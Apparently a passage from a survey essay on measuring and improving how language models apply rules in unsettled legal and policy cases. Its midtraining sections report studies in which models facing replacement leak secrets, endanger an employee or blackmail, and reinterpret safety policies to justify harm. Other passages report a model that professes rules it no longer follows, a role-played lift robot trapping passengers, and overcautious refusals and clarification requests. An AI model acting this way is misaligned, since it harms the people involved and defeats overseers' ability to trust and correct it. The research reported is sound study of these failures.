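Human panels also differ from one another, so a model's difference from a panel should be compared with the difference between panels rather than with zero. Ten experts drawn at random from a profession split 60/30/10 will differ from the whole profession by about 0.15 on average. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), two groups of human annotators differed by an average of 0.45 on detailed labels. GPT-5 differed from the humans by 0.57 and a combination of models by 0.49, so the combination did nearly as well as another group of people. The choice of experts also matters, because a panel of only Hanafi jurists might be unanimous on a question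 that divides the four Sunni schools.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a case where the distance formula is misleading. The paper's untrained model gave almost no probability to any of the listed answers, which the formula turns into a distance of about 0.5. That looks better than the distance of 1 a model would get for confidently choosing an answer no expert gave. Adding an "other" category fixes this.

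*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models differed most from people where people disagreed, so unsettled cases are likely to be the hardest for this measure. A developer could reduce the distance by raising the sampling temperature, but that would also make the model less reliable on settled questions. It is often more useful to ask the model to estimate how experts are divided and apply the formula to that estimate. The user can then see the disagreement in a single reply.

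### Rulings after the training cut-off

Researchers can wait for authorities to decide new cases, then check whether the model predicted the decisions. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the model can't have memorised a ruling from after its training data ended.

A model may still learn the result from the description of the case. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, using material written after the judges had decided. They identified 4% of the text features as giving away the outcome, and a model trained on only those features did better than human experts. When they hid those features and retrained the models, scores hardly fell, so the rest of the text was informative too. A fair test still needs a description of the facts written before the ruling.

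Suitable new rulings can be scarce. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found that only two of the models it tested had published cut-off dates early enough for every 2025 decision to be new to them. Researchers can also change the names in older cases to test whether a model depends on recognising them. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), changing the names barely affected GPT-6 Luna Decisions, whose score on a test about the holdings of American cases fell from 73.8 to 73.3.

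High agreement with later rulings can also come from always guessing the same outcome. In the European data, a program that always predicted a violation would have been right in about 70% of the Chamber test cases.

In unsettled cases, this measure can rank models differently from the distance measure. Suppose the judges who might hear a case would split 60/40. A model that always predicts the majority view will match the ruling 60% of the time, although its distance from the judges' opinions is 0.40. A model that reproduces the split has a distance of zero but matches the ruling only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. The majority view is the better prediction, but a person who wants to know whether the law is settled needs to hear about the split.

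### Cases that earlier rulings decide

Past rulings settle some new cases *a fortiori*, because the new case is at least as strong as the old one on every relevant point. A researcher can count how often a model decides such cases the wrong way.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) gives an example based on Horty's work on precedent. A court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A motorized scooter that is just as dangerous must then also count as a vehicle, and a child's tricycle, which people ride only for fun, must not. An ambulance raises a consideration the court never weighed, so the precedent allows either ruling. The test therefore includes the scooter and the tricycle but not the ambulance.

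Researchers can also look for contradictions among the model's rulings. If a researcher starts with precedents that don't conflict and adds the model's rulings one at a time, the model introduced any conflict that appears. This works even for cases the precedents leave open, because each ruling restricts later ones.

The precedents must include decisions for both sides. In the trade secrets example, the decision for the plaintiff in case A settled seven other combinations of factors, all in the plaintiff's favour. A program that always ruled for plaintiffs would get all seven right. The result also depends on who identifies the factors. If a model describes deception as hard bargaining, its ruling may be consistent with its own description of the case but not with what happened.

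### Whether the citations support the answer

A researcher can check an answer's reasons by calculating the share of its citations that exist and support the claims attached to them. If an answer cites ten passages, and nine exist but only seven support the model's claims, it scores 70%.

The faults in the other three vary. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on the European Union's data protection regulation and its Saudi counterpart. The scoring distinguishes between citing a real but irrelevant article, a nonexistent one, and a repealed one. The models could also reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure, so the test never forced them to invent one.

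A passage can support an answer that is incorrect, for example because a later law has replaced the passage. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) therefore grades support, correctness and completeness separately.

The easiest way to score well on citation accuracy is to cite very little or leave out anything inconvenient. An answer about the electric fan could quote Karelitz accurately, never mention Auerbach, and get 100%. A researcher should therefore also ask experts which authorities a good answer needs, and count how many the model included. Even a complete set of accurate citations doesn't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. In the experiment on guide dogs and parrots, a rule's purpose affected the models' ratings even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned it.

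### Telling settled cases from unsettled ones

Researchers can also ask a model whether the corpus settles each case. The model can err by calling a settled case unsettled or an unsettled case settled. If its score is the average of its accuracy on settled cases and its accuracy on unsettled ones, a model that always gives the same answer will get only 50%.

A subtler shortcut is to call a case unsettled whenever its facts are strange. National park regulations settle the case of an electric wheelchair, for example, even though it sounds hard. The test should include unusual cases that have clear answers and ordinary cases that don't.

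The main difficulty is labeling which questions are settled, because a small panel of experts can miss disagreement in their profession. If the profession is divided 60/40 on a question, three experts drawn from it will be unanimous 28% of the time ($0.6^3+0.4^3$), and a researcher who trusted them would wrongly label the question as settled. Ten experts would be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

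### Sixteen law professors

Most of these measures need experts, who are expensive and often disagree about which answer is right. They may find it easier to compare two answers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that had access to the course textbook, answered the same questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers 2,918 times, without knowing who had written them, and each time chose the one they would rather give a student.

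The models won about 75% of the comparisons with professors. On average, the judges flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, against 12.1% of the professors' answers. The professors were told to take no more than three minutes and to avoid research. Longer answers tended to win, but Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of style did not fully explain the models' advantage.

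Very little of this evidence concerns unsettled cases. The professors labelled only ten of the 40 questions they wrote as involving a vague standard or lacking a clear rule. Eight of those ten were about doctrine or policy, and two were about how the law applies to new facts. One of the two was whether a roofing company had accepted a customer's offer when it had listed the materials for the job but not loaded its trucks.

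Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a common preference for the models would explain. The argument is more convincing for policy questions, where pairs of judges agreed 77% of the time, than for questions about new facts, where they agreed about 65% of the time. Judges preferred Gemini's answer 74% of the time on questions about new facts, and two judges choosing independently at that rate would have agreed about 62% of the time.

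Preferences are also an indirect measure of fidelity, because the professors weighed accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student together. They preferred Gemini to NotebookLM about 60% of the time, even though only NotebookLM had the textbook. Comparisons are still useful for ranking answers that all fall within the defensible range. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) extends the method to other legal work, with several attorneys ranking the answers. It suggests separate leaderboards for individual attorneys because their standards may reasonably differ.

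### Using models as judges

To compare more models, Salinas and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as the judge. They first checked it against the sixteen professors, and it agreed with the majority choice of the other judges as often as the best-matching professor did. It then made 42,652 comparisons.

A panel of models might seem safer than one, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

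$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. These were not legal questions, and some items may have had no right answer, but the warning applies to any panel of models. Researchers who report that several model judges agree need to check a sample against people as well.

### Who should run the test?

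The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of judges. In *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues identify six decisions behind every benchmark: what task to test, which questions to ask, how to run the systems, what to measure, which systems to include and how much to publish. They describe an academic study that found hallucinations in 33% of a Thomson Reuters research tool's answers. The company reported an error rate of about 10% in its own tests, but outsiders cannot tell why the figures differ because it did not publish its questions. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised 94% accuracy on a task so easy that a program that only counted words could do almost as well.

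Guha and colleagues think that every likely organiser has a weakness. Companies that sell legal AI have the money and skill, but gain from choosing questions that suit their products. Law firms know what lawyers ask, but compete and have reason to keep the results secret. Academics have less to gain from a particular result, but often lack money and access to commercial systems. Journals also expect them to publish their questions, which can then end up in training data. Public bodies have a duty to serve everyone but usually lack technical staff.

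The examples make this argument about incentives plausible, but they don't measure how much incentives distort results. Unsettled cases increase this risk because the organiser also chooses which readings count as defensible. A retailer testing its own returns agent could list every refusal as defensible and report a perfect score.

### Proving the closed part

Some parts of a corpus can be checked without a panel. Under German law, if a notice starts a one-month period on 31 January 2027, the period ends on 28 February because February has no 31st. That day is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. Heydari and Leowald propose using a language model to translate rules like these into a formal language, then using a separate program to prove properties of the translation.

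Their language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes. In Catala, a rule has a general case and exceptions. If the general condition holds and no exception applies, the program returns the general result. If exactly one exception applies, it returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict, and if neither the general case nor an exception applies, it reports a gap. Researchers could use these reports to label cases as settled or unsettled without a vote among experts. But the reports would only identify conflicts and gaps. The program can't determine whether a bicycle is a vehicle, because somebody has to enter "yes" or "no" before it runs.

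Heydari and Leowald offer a more limited guarantee for open-textured questions. For example, US courts consider five factors when they decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five in a permitted order, but not that the argument is right to call the activity economic.

Heydari and Leowald would also use the checker to train the translating model. The model writes several translations of a rule. Each earns full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial marks if it is well formed but fails some tests, and nothing if it is malformed. Training then makes the higher-scoring translations more likely. They argue that the model cannot game this reward, as it might with a human or model judge, because the checker never accepts a false proof.

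That is true of the proof but not of the translation. Suppose the model wrongly starts the one-month period on the day the notice arrives instead of the day after. The checker could still prove that the deadline never falls before the notice, which is one of the properties Heydari and Leowald propose to verify. Only a worked example with the correct date would expose the mistake. They acknowledge this gap between a law and its translation, and they have not yet compared their system with others. They also expect the unsettled part of the law to shrink as courts decide more cases. It may, but each new technology can raise new unsettled questions, as the e-bike did for the park service.

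### A test built from pairs

The measures are most informative when a researcher controls what makes a case settled. For example, the original airline clause on delayed flights does not make clear whether a customer who keeps her booking may have a certificate. A researcher could write a strict version, which adds that she must first change or cancel the booking, and a lenient version, which adds that she need not. The customer, the flight and the question stay the same.

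A faithful agent refuses the certificate under the strict version and issues it under the lenient one. Under the original, which leaves the question unsettled, it explains the doubt and passes the request to someone with authority to decide. An agent that always refuses fails the lenient version, and one that always defers fails both the strict and lenient versions. Each settled version forms a pair with the original, differing from it by one sentence. For Jewish law, a pair could be the question about papaya with and without the name of the rabbi whose published ruling the questioner follows.

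At least ten experts should work separately on each item, marking every defensible answer, their own preference and the authorities that a good answer needs. The model should answer each item several times, in several plain wordings. Each measure then applies to particular items, and carries its own assumption about whether unsettled cases have right answers:

| Measure | Items | Assumption about right answers |
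|---|---|---|
| Defensible answers | Unsettled | Several answers can be faithful, as Hart thought |
| Distance from expert opinion | Unsettled | None, if it only describes opinion. For Dworkin, a split means that some experts are probably wrong |
| Later rulings | Unsettled, once an authority decides them | For Hart, the ruling makes the answer. For Dworkin, it is evidence of the answer and can be mistaken |
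| A fortiori violations | Settled by precedent | Earlier decisions bind. Dworkin would allow that a few were mistakes |
| Supported citations | All | None, except that reasons must come from the corpus |
| Settled or unsettled | All | Some cases have no settled answer, as Hart thought. For Dworkin, this measures only whether a model notices disagreement |

The experts also need instructions on how to read the rules. Fuller would have them consider each rule's purpose, while Schauer would have them give strong priority to its wording. These approaches would produce different lists of defensible answers. The community that uses the corpus should choose between them, and the researcher should publish that choice with the results.

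Adding the six scores together would hide the conflicts between them, so a researcher should report each one separately. The test also needs far more items than the seven affected tasks in τ²-bench. With 200 unsettled items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, while with seven items it would be about 37 points.

The organiser could publish a sample of the items and keep the rest private, so that developers can see what the test involves without training on it. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) suggests that, if there is enough money, a public body could organise the test, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests face recognition systems. If there is less money, it recommends starting with subjects such as child custody and bankruptcy, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

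## Can training or drafting make extrapolation more faithful?

An airline that finds an unclear clause in its policy can rewrite the clause or tell its agent how to read it. It can also train the agent on the reasons behind the policy or on decided cases, or correct the agent's mistakes as they happen. Rewriting is the most direct remedy, but it requires authority over the rules. Nobody can redraft the Mishnah, so the developer of a chatbot for Jewish law has to work on the model instead.

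| Remedy | What it changes | What the main experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of interpretation | How a model reads a rule | Agreement among five models |
| Redrafting | The rule's wording | Agreement among one model's verdicts under twelve ways of reading |
| Teaching reasons | What a model learns in training | Preferences and safety conduct in new situations |
| Teaching cases | The decisions a model reasons from | Agreement with a group's own decisions |
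| Correction | The notes an agent consults | Success on tasks where the written policy gives the wrong answer |

### Telling models how to read

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies borrowed from law. The researchers took 56 principles from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reworded them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." Five open models, all now old, judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

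The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges find that a reply complies, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then gave all five judges the same instruction about how to read a rule. They tried twelve such instructions, adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. One was to read the rule textually, and another was to read it according to its purpose. Others were narrower, such as to treat a list as complete or to assume that every word adds something. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most.

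| The reply must... | No instruction | Textual reading | Purposive reading | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

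Most instructions helped a little, and the best one for each rule reduced disagreement by 25% to 33%. But no single instruction was best for every rule, and the researchers could identify the best one only after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would probably gain less.

The experiment also tested the models without telling them how to read the rules. In conversations where the textual and purposive instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' uninstructed verdicts matched the purposive one more often than the textual one. This varied by rule, and most of the models leaned towards a textual reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. The overall preference for purposive readings doesn't necessarily conflict with the refusals to buy flour for $10.01, because those models had to act on a rule themselves, while these only judged whether somebody else's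 reply complied.

A broad reading of a rule can also be a bad one. He and colleagues had GPT-4, now long out of date, play a robot that operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. After a passenger told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the robot shut a couple in the lift to protect them from infection. Sixteen hours later in the story, one of them was crying and the robot was still keeping the doors closed.

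### Redrafting the rule

Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement much more. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged replies under each of the twelve reading instructions in turn. In the more successful version, He and colleagues trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wordings that produced the same verdict under every instruction and, with a quarter of the weight, for staying close to the original text. The best redrafts of five rules lowered the average entropy by 72% to 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the reading instructions, because the researchers used different rules and a single judge.

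The redrafts suggest why the original rules caused so much disagreement. One rule required replies to "respect everyone's privacy", along with other rights, and its redraft required them not to infringe those rights. Under the original, a literal judge could fail a soup recipe for doing nothing to respect anyone's privacy, while a more relaxed judge would pass it because it does no harm. Both would pass it under the redraft. Much of the original disagreement was probably about whether a rule applied to unrelated conversations. Removing that doubt is useful, but it doesn't show that the judges would agree on a hard privacy question.

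Redrafting can also increase agreement by changing what a rule requires. The original rule on torture required replies to "discourage and oppose" it, but the redraft only forbids them from promoting or condoning it. A neutral history of torture arguably breaks the original rule but complies with the redraft. Seven human annotators thought, on balance, that the redraft preserved the rule's meaning, but its writers might have wanted the stronger duty.

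A simpler method, which only prompted the small model for revisions, turned the rule "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for a safety-promoting "song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the redraft loses the rule's purpose. Most annotators thought this method had preserved the meaning of only one rule in five. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgments need not match what the rule-maker intended.

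Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding rules that need attention than for judging whether a new wording is right. The stress test of model specifications used it to find such rules. Hart's warning about rigid definitions also applies to automatic redrafting, which makes rules more certain by deciding future cases in advance, though nobody has given it the authority to do so.

### Teaching the ratio

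Examples alone often fit several rules, just as the ban on wine left jurists with several possible ratios. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with chat transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. A model could learn from them to like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents discussing the first specification and another copy on documents discussing the second. This stage, which they call *midtraining*, comes after a model's general training and before fine-tuning on examples. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical cheese transcripts. These were the decided cases, and the copies differed only in the ratio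 they had learned from the documents. Afterwards the first copy preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a specification, all with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to make it about as long as the second. They tested two Qwen models by putting each in charge of a company's email. Each model discovered that the company might replace it, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

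Both reasons and subrules reduced harmful conduct. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret their own safety policies to justify a harmful action:

| Policy reinterpreted to justify harm | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Pascal complained of the same habit in the casuists, and on this measure reasons worked better against it. However, the experiment tested safety conduct, and the researchers knew that leaking secrets was wrong. In an unsettled question of tax or religious law, a surprising interpretation may be a good one, and no simple count can separate good interpretations from excuses.

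Anthropic reported that its own models also benefited from training on reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to blackmail people or sabotage research. These examples alone lowered the rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. These results again concern safety, but GPT-4o improved after training on people's explanations of exceptions, which suggests that reasons can help with everyday rules too.

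### Later tests of midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese transcripts. To show that the documents change what a model learns from the examples, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is the strength of a value, and the subscripts show whether the model received the midtraining documents ($M$), the examples ($E$), both or neither (0), the test is whether

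$$(T_{ME}-T_E)-(T_M-T_0)>0.$$

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five showed no reliable effect. Llama passed the test for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original materials and trained each model only once per condition, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

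Their main experiment is closer to applying a codified corpus, because it uses an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. Seven clauses can determine which crew gets a voyage, and none mentions cost. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the one the charter required.

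The model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still describe its clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. A developer who tested it only by asking about its rules would have found nothing wrong.

In another version, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five clauses, and only the charter documents covered the other two. GLM followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% when it had never seen the documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents included worked examples of the two clauses, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions. The researchers also invented a dialect of Python and demonstrated four of its eight tested rules in fine-tuning. GLM's use of the other four fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after.

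These are fictional domain rules, so the results are more relevant to statutes and company policies than the blackmail results are. But the charter always gives one answer, so the experiment tests whether a model will apply a settled rule that it has read about but not practised in fine-tuning. This is only a first step towards handling an unsettled case.

Midtraining still gave some protection against bad examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated the safety experiment with 2% of the examples contradicting the specification, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 31% of the time after midtraining and 65% without it. With no contradictory examples, the midtrained model misbehaved 6% of the time. Baines and colleagues also report that Desiree Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure (*Constitutional Midtraining*, 2026).

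Two large developers also had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on stories about AI systems behaving well or badly. The stories affected its answers to similar questions, but most of the effect disappeared after the model learned to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than a specification with reasons, so the study doesn't directly test Li's method. In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash helped on most of its safety tests, though early versions could name the desired traits before they reliably showed them. Practice on realistic scenarios may have more lasting effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that gains from this method persisted when users tried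 to undermine them.

The Google DeepMind team also made a mistake when they trained the model to ask for clarification if a question left out something important. Their examples were reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A developer who trains a chatbot to defer on cases its rules don't settle should therefore include plenty of clear cases in the training data too.

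### Teaching with decided cases

In *Case Repositories* (2023), written when models were much weaker, Kevin Feng, Quan Ze Chen and colleagues proposed starting from decisions about cases rather than from principles. They would collect questions that people might ask an AI in a field such as legal advice, and have experts name the features that matter. A language model would then vary those features to produce new cases, and members of the public would judge them. The method resembles the casuists' practice of changing one circumstance at a time, except that the public, rather than theologians, would judge the cases.

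The proposal didn't show that models trained on such a collection extrapolate better. Chen and Amy Zhang tested a related idea in *Case Law Grounding* by having people and models decide new cases using either written guidelines or similar past decisions. The past decisions brought their answers closer to those of the group whose norms they were applying. This is encouraging for a community that agrees on its cases, but less so for one with several schools, where each decision would need a label showing whose ruling it was.

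Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares training on principles with Dworkin's theory of law and training on cases with Cass Sunstein's. In the first approach, which Anthropic called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using general principles. Dworkin's judge likewise decides a new case by the principles that best justify the settled law. Sunstein's judge compares the new case with earlier ones and looks for a modest reason that people with different theories can accept. The American commission on medical research reached many of its conclusions this way. Caputo argues that developers could learn from how lawyers combine rules and cases.

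Training on principles requires a corpus that shows how much weight each principle carries, and a bare list of principles doesn't show that. Training on cases requires a corpus that shows which resemblances matter. Even a case repository as small as the six goods in the hadith on usury would support three different rulings on rice, iron and eggs. The cheese experiment is some evidence for using both principles and cases, since documents and examples together generally had more effect than documents alone.

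### Learning from correction

A company can also let its agent make mistakes in testing, then tell it what it should have done. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *PolicyBank*. After each conversation, a second model reviews what the agent did and what a developer said about it, then updates a set of notes. Each note covers one kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists when it applies, what to check and who qualifies. The agent looks up the relevant notes in later conversations, but the written policy stays the same.

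The researchers tested the system on τ-bench, using tasks where the answer key conflicts with the written policy. Other researchers had treated these conflicts as errors in the key. Choi and colleagues instead supposed that the key shows what the company really wants and that the policy states it badly. They found three kinds of gap:

- The policy lists examples that sound like a complete list. Travel insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the key also accepts other reasons.
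- The policy omits an exception. Customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, but the key lets someone with a broken chair have an identical one.
- The policy adds a condition that the company doesn't intend. This is how the researchers read the clause on delayed flights that Cao found unclear, because the key compensates customers who keep their bookings.

For each affected task, the researchers wrote three new tasks with the same gap, 30 in all, and gave them to the agent straight after the original. The table shows how often the agent succeeded at these new tasks in a single attempt.

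| Model and policy | No notes | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 78% |

Gemini succeeded on the airline tasks 1% of the time with no notes, 74% with PolicyBank, and 90% when a person wrote the missing clarification. PolicyBank therefore closed $(74-1)/(90-1)=82\%$ of the gap. This headline result depends on counting single attempts. Gemini succeeded on all four attempts 48% of the time with PolicyBank and 87% with the human clarification, so PolicyBank closed only 55% of the gap by that stricter measure.

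The agent's success depended heavily on the type of correction. When the developer said only whether the agent had passed or failed, Gemini's success rate was 31%, and it never succeeded on all four of four attempts. The better results came from explanations such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent", which nearly state the missing rule. PolicyBank is good evidence that an agent can remember a ruling and apply it to similar cases, but weak evidence that the agent could have reached the ruling itself. This may be the right way to divide the work in an unsettled case, since someone with authority decides the question and the agent extrapolates only a short way from the answer.

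One note developed much like a common-law rule. After a correction about insurance, the agent covered too many cancellations, including a voluntary one that didn't qualify. A later correction led it to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. This rule is still doubtful, because in one task the agent is supposed to cover a customer whose reason is a "change of plans".

The system also depends on the person who corrects it to be right. If the answer keys were mistaken, as other researchers thought, the agent learned to repeat the mistakes. Choi and colleagues leave the problem of unreliable feedback to future work. But because the notes are readable, a manager can find and remove a bad ruling, which is much harder once a model has learned it in training.

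### What developers say about gaps

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect their specifications to leave cases open. Anthropic's earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles than on judgment in particular situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that the document leaves many questions unanswered and asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes it "the most coherent version of itself", based on the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and the company's broader intentions. This is close to Dworkin's method, although Dworkin gave less weight to authors' intentions.

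OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a specification that relies more on structure. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. The specification opens with the company's goals, which should help the model resolve ambiguities, but the model should not pursue those goals on its own initiative. For grey areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations to weigh and short examples of good and bad replies, mostly from near the boundary of a rule. It compares this arrangement to a constitution with case law. A Lawfare interview about Anthropic's constitution also discussed whether case law might develop around that document.

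Anthropic argues for judgment on the grounds that rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when people follow them where they no longer serve their purpose. The company also worries that a rigid rule may teach a model more than the rule itself. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that won't help the person, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. *Claude's new constitution* says that explaining Anthropic's intentions and reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. A model that knows a rule's purpose can reason from that purpose in cases the rule's wording doesn't settle.

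OpenAI argues that more intelligent models still need explicit rules, because people disagree about values and a model can't deduce which trade-off they would choose. A model also sees little of a user's situation, and a written policy makes its replies more predictable. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide the boundaries itself and the public would have no text to criticise. Published rules let people tell faults from intended behaviour and oblige a company to announce when it changes its position. Schauer gave similar reasons for following a rule's wording.

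Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches overlap in practice. Anthropic accepts that rules are more transparent and harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions where a mistake would be catastrophic. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters. In Li's comparison, reasons and subrules both improved on bare rules, so the results don't settle the companies' disagreement.

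A developer's instructions for reading its own specification may also be wrong for someone else's texts. Anthropic can ask Claude to read its constitution in the way that makes it most coherent, because Anthropic wrote the document and can decide how Claude should interpret it. The Zahiri jurists refused to read the hadith on usury that way, so a chatbot that answers for their school should apply the ban only to the six goods the hadith names, even if the result looks incoherent to everyone else.
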